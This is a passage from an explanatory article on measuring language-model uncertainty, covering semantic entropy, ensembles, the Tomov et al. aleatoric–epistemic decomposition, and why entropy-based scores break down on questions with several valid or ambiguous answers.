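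Taking more samples from one model helped less than sampling from several models. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.74 for 5 samples from the same model and 0.77 for 20. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the same paper's main results for TriviaQA show a lead of only about four points with ten answers.

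## Questions with more than one right answer

Samples can also disagree when the model is right. Saturn, Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune all have rings, so a model asked to name one planet with rings can give four different correct answers. If the samples are split evenly among the four planets, semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, well above the 0.90 nats for the model that was unsure of Australia's capital.

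Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found this problem with computer programs in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They drew 200 answers per question at a temperature of 1, from models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and estimated the entropy of the answers. On trivia, the largest model's entropy was lower on average for questions it got right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the models grew, as measured by AUROC. Larger models solved harder problems, but they also often wrote a variety of correct programs, which raised entropy even though the answers were right.

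Part of this is the paraphrase problem again. Kadavath and colleagues computed entropy over exact texts, so two programs that did the same thing in different ways counted as different answers. Running the programs on the same inputs and grouping them by output would remove much of that variation. Grouping doesn't help with the planet example, because Saturn and Neptune are different answers.

### Comparing the model with the true distribution

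Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe a question by its true distribution, which gives each valid answer a share. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the true shares and p₁, p₂ and so on the model's probabilities for the same answers. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two:

total = −(t₁ ln p₁ + t₂ ln p₂ + …)

It splits exactly into two parts:

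aleatoric part = −(t₁ ln t₁ + t₂ ln t₂ + …)

epistemic part = t₁ ln(t₁/p₁) + t₂ ln(t₂/p₂) + …

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true distribution and the model's, and is zero only if the two are identical. Unlike the between-run variance, it depends on the true distribution, so nobody can calculate it from samples alone. The practical question is whether a sample-based score, such as entropy, at least rises and falls with the mismatch.

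### Why entropy works with one right answer

If a question has only one right answer, that answer's true share is 1, the aleatoric part is zero, and the mismatch is −ln p(right answer). Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case.

The first is that high entropy guarantees a mismatch. If there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.82 nats, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above about 0.70, so the mismatch is at least −ln 0.70, or 0.36. The guarantee weakens when more answers are possible. A model could put a probability of 0.70 on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over 1,000 wrong ones. Its entropy would be 2.68 nats, but the mismatch would still be only 0.36 and its most common answer would be right.

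The second result is that low entropy usually means a small mismatch, provided the model is good on average. An entropy of at most 0.20 nats means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 0.05, so the mismatch is at least −ln 0.05, or 3.0. If the average mismatch over all questions is 0.3, then at most 10% of the questions can have errors this large. Suppose 80% of the questions have low entropy. At most 10/80 of those, or 12.5%, can then be confident errors. In general,

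share of low-entropy questions with a small mismatch ≥ 1 − L / (c × s)

where L is the average mismatch, c is the smallest mismatch a confident error can have, and s is the share of questions with low entropy.

The theorem guarantees very little when consistent errors are as frequent as gpt-4.1's on GPQA, because such errors greatly raise the average mismatch.

### Why it fails with several

When a question may have more than one right answer, the same spread of answers can be entirely right or mostly wrong. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over three options. If all three are equally valid, the mismatch between the model and the truth is zero. If only one is valid, the mismatch is −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. The entropy of the model's answers is 1.10 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

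| Model's probabilities | Valid answers | Entropy | Aleatoric part | Mismatch | Right samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | all three equally | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | the first only | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | all three equally | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.98 | 100% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | the first only | 0.11 | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |

The proof for any model output compares two cases. In the first, the true distribution is identical to the model's, so the mismatch is zero. In the second, the only right answer is the option to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With K options, that probability is at most 1/K, so the mismatch is at least ln K. Any score calculated from the model's distribution has the same value in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

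Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three models each give the same answer every time, but their answers differ from one another. Their mutual information, the between-model part of the entropy, is then as high as it can be. But if all three answers are equally valid, the average of the models' output distributions matches the true distribution exactly.

### An experiment with answer frequencies from Wikipedia

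To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true distributions. They started from two existing sets. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, had collected questions that ask for several answers, such as the components of the fire triangle. AmbigQA consists of Google searches, many of which have more than one reading. The researchers reworded each question to ask for a single answer and estimated the true shares as follows:

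1. Find passages in the English Wikipedia that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers.
2. Use a language model to check that each passage really states the fact.
3. Divide each answer's count by the total for the question.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer had a true share of roughly a third. The remaining set had 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

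They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The seven scores were semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely text, a similarity-weighted score called SAR, two kinds of probe, the mutual information of a three-model ensemble, and iterative prompting. Iterative prompting puts a possible answer in the prompt and measures how much this changes the model's own answer. The researchers measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by mismatch. As with AUROC, guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the range over the models for four of the scores.

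| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the most likely text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.80 on TriviaQA to 0.52 on MAQA. The ensemble was among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA.

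Larger models had the same trouble here as in Kadavath and colleagues' programming test. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion weights, the figure for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the valid answers and scatter their guesses, so for them high entropy still correlates with ignorance.

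On the most ambiguous questions, some scores did worse than guessing. If many answers are equally valid, a model that gives only one of them has low entropy but a large mismatch.

### Are corpus frequencies the right standard?

The drop on MAQA partly reflects how the researchers defined a good answer. In the third row of the earlier table, the model nearly always gives the same valid answer, and every sample is right. Yet its mismatch is 1.98, while the model in the second row, which is wrong two times out of three, has a mismatch of 1.10.

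One such question in the experiment asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. In the Wikipedia counts, Elsa has a share of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. The researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer that never appears in the samples, so a model that always answers Elsa has a mismatch of about 0.9 and one that always answers Anna has about 2.5, even though both are always right. Such cases are probably common, because the instruction-tuned models had an entropy near zero on most questions, even when several answers were valid.

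The counts may not be the right target for a model either. They measure how often Wikipedia mentions a fact, which need not match how often people would give it as an answer. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited training data. Two other collections of text gave similar distributions, but this only shows that the counts are stable across sources.

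Errors in the counts would also lower the measured performance of every score. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the counts, the figure for semantic entropy on MAQA fell from 0.55 to as low as 0.50 for Gemma 3 12B. They regard this as further support for their conclusion, but less certain counts make any score look worse, however good it is.

Matching a distribution is the right goal for some tasks. A weather forecaster should say "rain" with the right probability, and a model that simulates a survey should reproduce the spread of opinions. But someone who asks for one planet with rings only needs a valid answer. Someone who asks which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, an example from the same paper, needs one that suits them, and how often Wikipedia mentions a drug is a poor guide to whether it does.

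The impossibility result does not depend on Wikipedia, though. The model's output is the same in the first two rows of the table, but all its answers are right in one row and two-thirds are wrong in the other. Entropy cannot distinguish these cases under either standard.

### Accepting any valid answer

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what most users want. They took questions from MAQA and wrote two versions of each, one with a single right answer and one that asked for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Any valid answer counted as right. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of semantic entropy on 539 questions of each kind.

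| Model | Accuracy, one right answer | Accuracy, several | PRR, one right answer | PRR, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 |

The average score fell from 0.589 to 0.429, but semantic entropy was still useful. The score hardly changed for the two weakest models and dropped a lot for the two most accurate ones. This fits the idea that a model that knows more valid answers gives more varied answers even when it is right. GPT-4.1's drop is uncertain because the model made only 28 errors on the first kind of question and 44 on the second. Llama 3.3 70B made 62 and 83, and its drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

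Faulty labels may explain part of these drops. The three smaller models were more accurate when any valid answer counted, as expected, but the two larger ones were less accurate. They may have given valid answers missing from the reference lists. The comparison with a human annotator would not have revealed this, because the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge model. Such label errors matter most when a model makes few real errors. A model's stated confidence in its answer need not fall because other answers are also valid, yet the PRR of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295. Label errors could also explain this drop.

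A designer can avoid much of the problem by asking for all the valid answers at once. "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three right answers, but "name all the components" has only one, the full list. A model that knows the list should give it in every sample, though the order may vary. Yang and colleagues asked for lists and found that agreement between five samples still predicted correctness across models and tasks. The entropy of each answer's first token was a less consistent predictor. On factual questions, its AUROC was 0.69 for Mistral 7B with both single answers and lists, but for Qwen 1.5 7B it fell from 0.72 with single answers to 0.64 with lists. Asking for a list works only if the list is short enough to complete, which rules out questions such as "name an animal that lives in the desert".

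### Asking what the question means

Some questions have several right answers only because they are unclear. AmbigQA includes the question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" Its reference answers are granite for the continental crust and mafic rocks for the oceanic crust. A system that recognises the ambiguity can ask the user which meaning they intend.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method by Bairu Hou and colleagues (2024) that estimates how much of the uncertainty a clarification would remove. The model writes several clarified versions of the question and answers each one. The score is

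ambiguity = entropy of the answers to the question − average entropy of the answers to each clarified version

Suppose half the sampled answers are granite and half are mafic rocks, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If the model always answers granite when the question specifies the continental crust and mafic rocks when it specifies the oceanic crust, the average entropy after clarification is zero. All of the original entropy then comes from ambiguity, and the system should ask the user which crust they mean. If the answers to each clarified question still split evenly, the average entropy stays at 0.69 and the score is zero. A clarification would not help, and the model probably doesn't know the answer.

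Hou and colleagues call this score aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, whereas a user can remove this kind by clarifying the question. They favour using the same calculation to choose which clarifying question to ask, as Kobalczyk and colleagues did in 2025. The best question is the one expected to reduce the entropy most. Asking "Continental or oceanic?" would reduce it by 0.69, and a question that makes no difference to the answer would not reduce it.

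A model can also answer an unclear question the same way every time because it settles on one reading. Goloburda and colleagues removed essential details from their single-answer questions, producing questions such as "When was that building constructed?" None of the five models asked for clarification more than 3.5% of the time, and three never did. This was partly because the prompt told them to provide "only the answer". Still, uncertainty scores were lower for these unanswerable questions than for ordinary wrong answers.

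If the model always answers "granite", the entropy of its answers to the original question is zero, and the formula above does not detect the ambiguity. Pooling the answers to the clarified versions avoids this. Half of the pooled answers are "granite" and half are "mafic rocks", so the first term is 0.69 again.

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had PaLM write out one reading of an ambiguous question before answering it. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and counted how many matched the greedy answer. This count was the most reliable signal for deciding when not to answer, and its advantage over token probability and self-assessment was larger on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. These results may differ from Tomov and colleagues' near-random ones because Cole and colleagues tested whether the score predicted right answers,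 not whether it tracked the mismatch with a distribution.

Clarifying a question takes extra model runs. With five clarified versions and five samples of each, a system must generate 25 answers as well as the clarifications. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that this makes such methods too slow for answering medical questions in real time. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes skipping the answers and measuring ambiguity from the plausible readings alone. This can show that a question is unclear, but a system would still need another score to tell whether the model can answer each reading correctly.

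### Predicting ambiguity from the samples

Recognising ambiguous questions from the samples already drawn would take less computation, but these samples contain little information about ambiguity. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried was right 58% of the time, while guessing "ambiguous" for every question would have been right 53% of the time. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for separating ambiguous questions from clear ones in AmbigQA. Using the network's internal values instead gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73.

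Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, then used it to blend two error predictors:

error score = (1 − a) × predictor for clear questions + a × predictor for ambiguous questions

With Qwen3 14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. The paper gives the example of a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which has two valid answers, 21 and 256. Semantic entropy alone gave a 73.8% chance of error, and a variant of the method that adjusts the error score for ambiguity lowered that estimate to 0%.

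The improvement may not come from knowing which questions are ambiguous. Replacing the estimated probabilities with the actual ambiguity labels gave smaller gains, to 0.471 and 0.673. The difference is clearer for iterative prompting, whose PRR on TriviaQA was 0.204 alone, 0.568 with the estimated probabilities and 0.196 with the labels. Since the labels didn't help there, the estimates must contain other information about errors. The paper lists other uncertainty scores and internal values among the features for predicting ambiguity, and these can predict errors directly. When the error predictor already had all the uncertainty scores, the blend raised the PRR on AmbigQA only from 0.555 to 0.571.

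### Models that represent ambiguity themselves

The impossibility result applies to scores that use only one distribution over answers, so it need not hold for a model that expresses more than that. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state a whole distribution as its answer, such as an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain. The spread within one response then represents ambiguity, and differences between responses represent the model's own uncertainty. If ten samples all give three answers a third each, the model consistently treats those answers as equally valid, but if the split changes from sample to sample, the model is unsure. The approach requires the model to state sensible probabilities, and stated confidence has often been a poor guide to errors.

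Tomov and colleagues recommend building the distinction into training. One approach they cite, by Daniel Johnson and colleagues (2024), trains a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question, which separates two cases that look identical in a single answer. Suppose the model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each. If it has learned that all three are valid, a first answer of "heat" should not change its prediction for the second. If it has learned that only one is valid, but not which one, a first answer of "heat" should make it predict "heat" again.

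Iterative prompting is meant to get the same information from an existing model by putting an answer in the prompt. It works poorly on ambiguous questions, which Tomov and colleagues attribute to its unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading text in the prompt. Training a model on pairs of answers could teach it to respond correctly, but this requires at least two independent answers to each training question.
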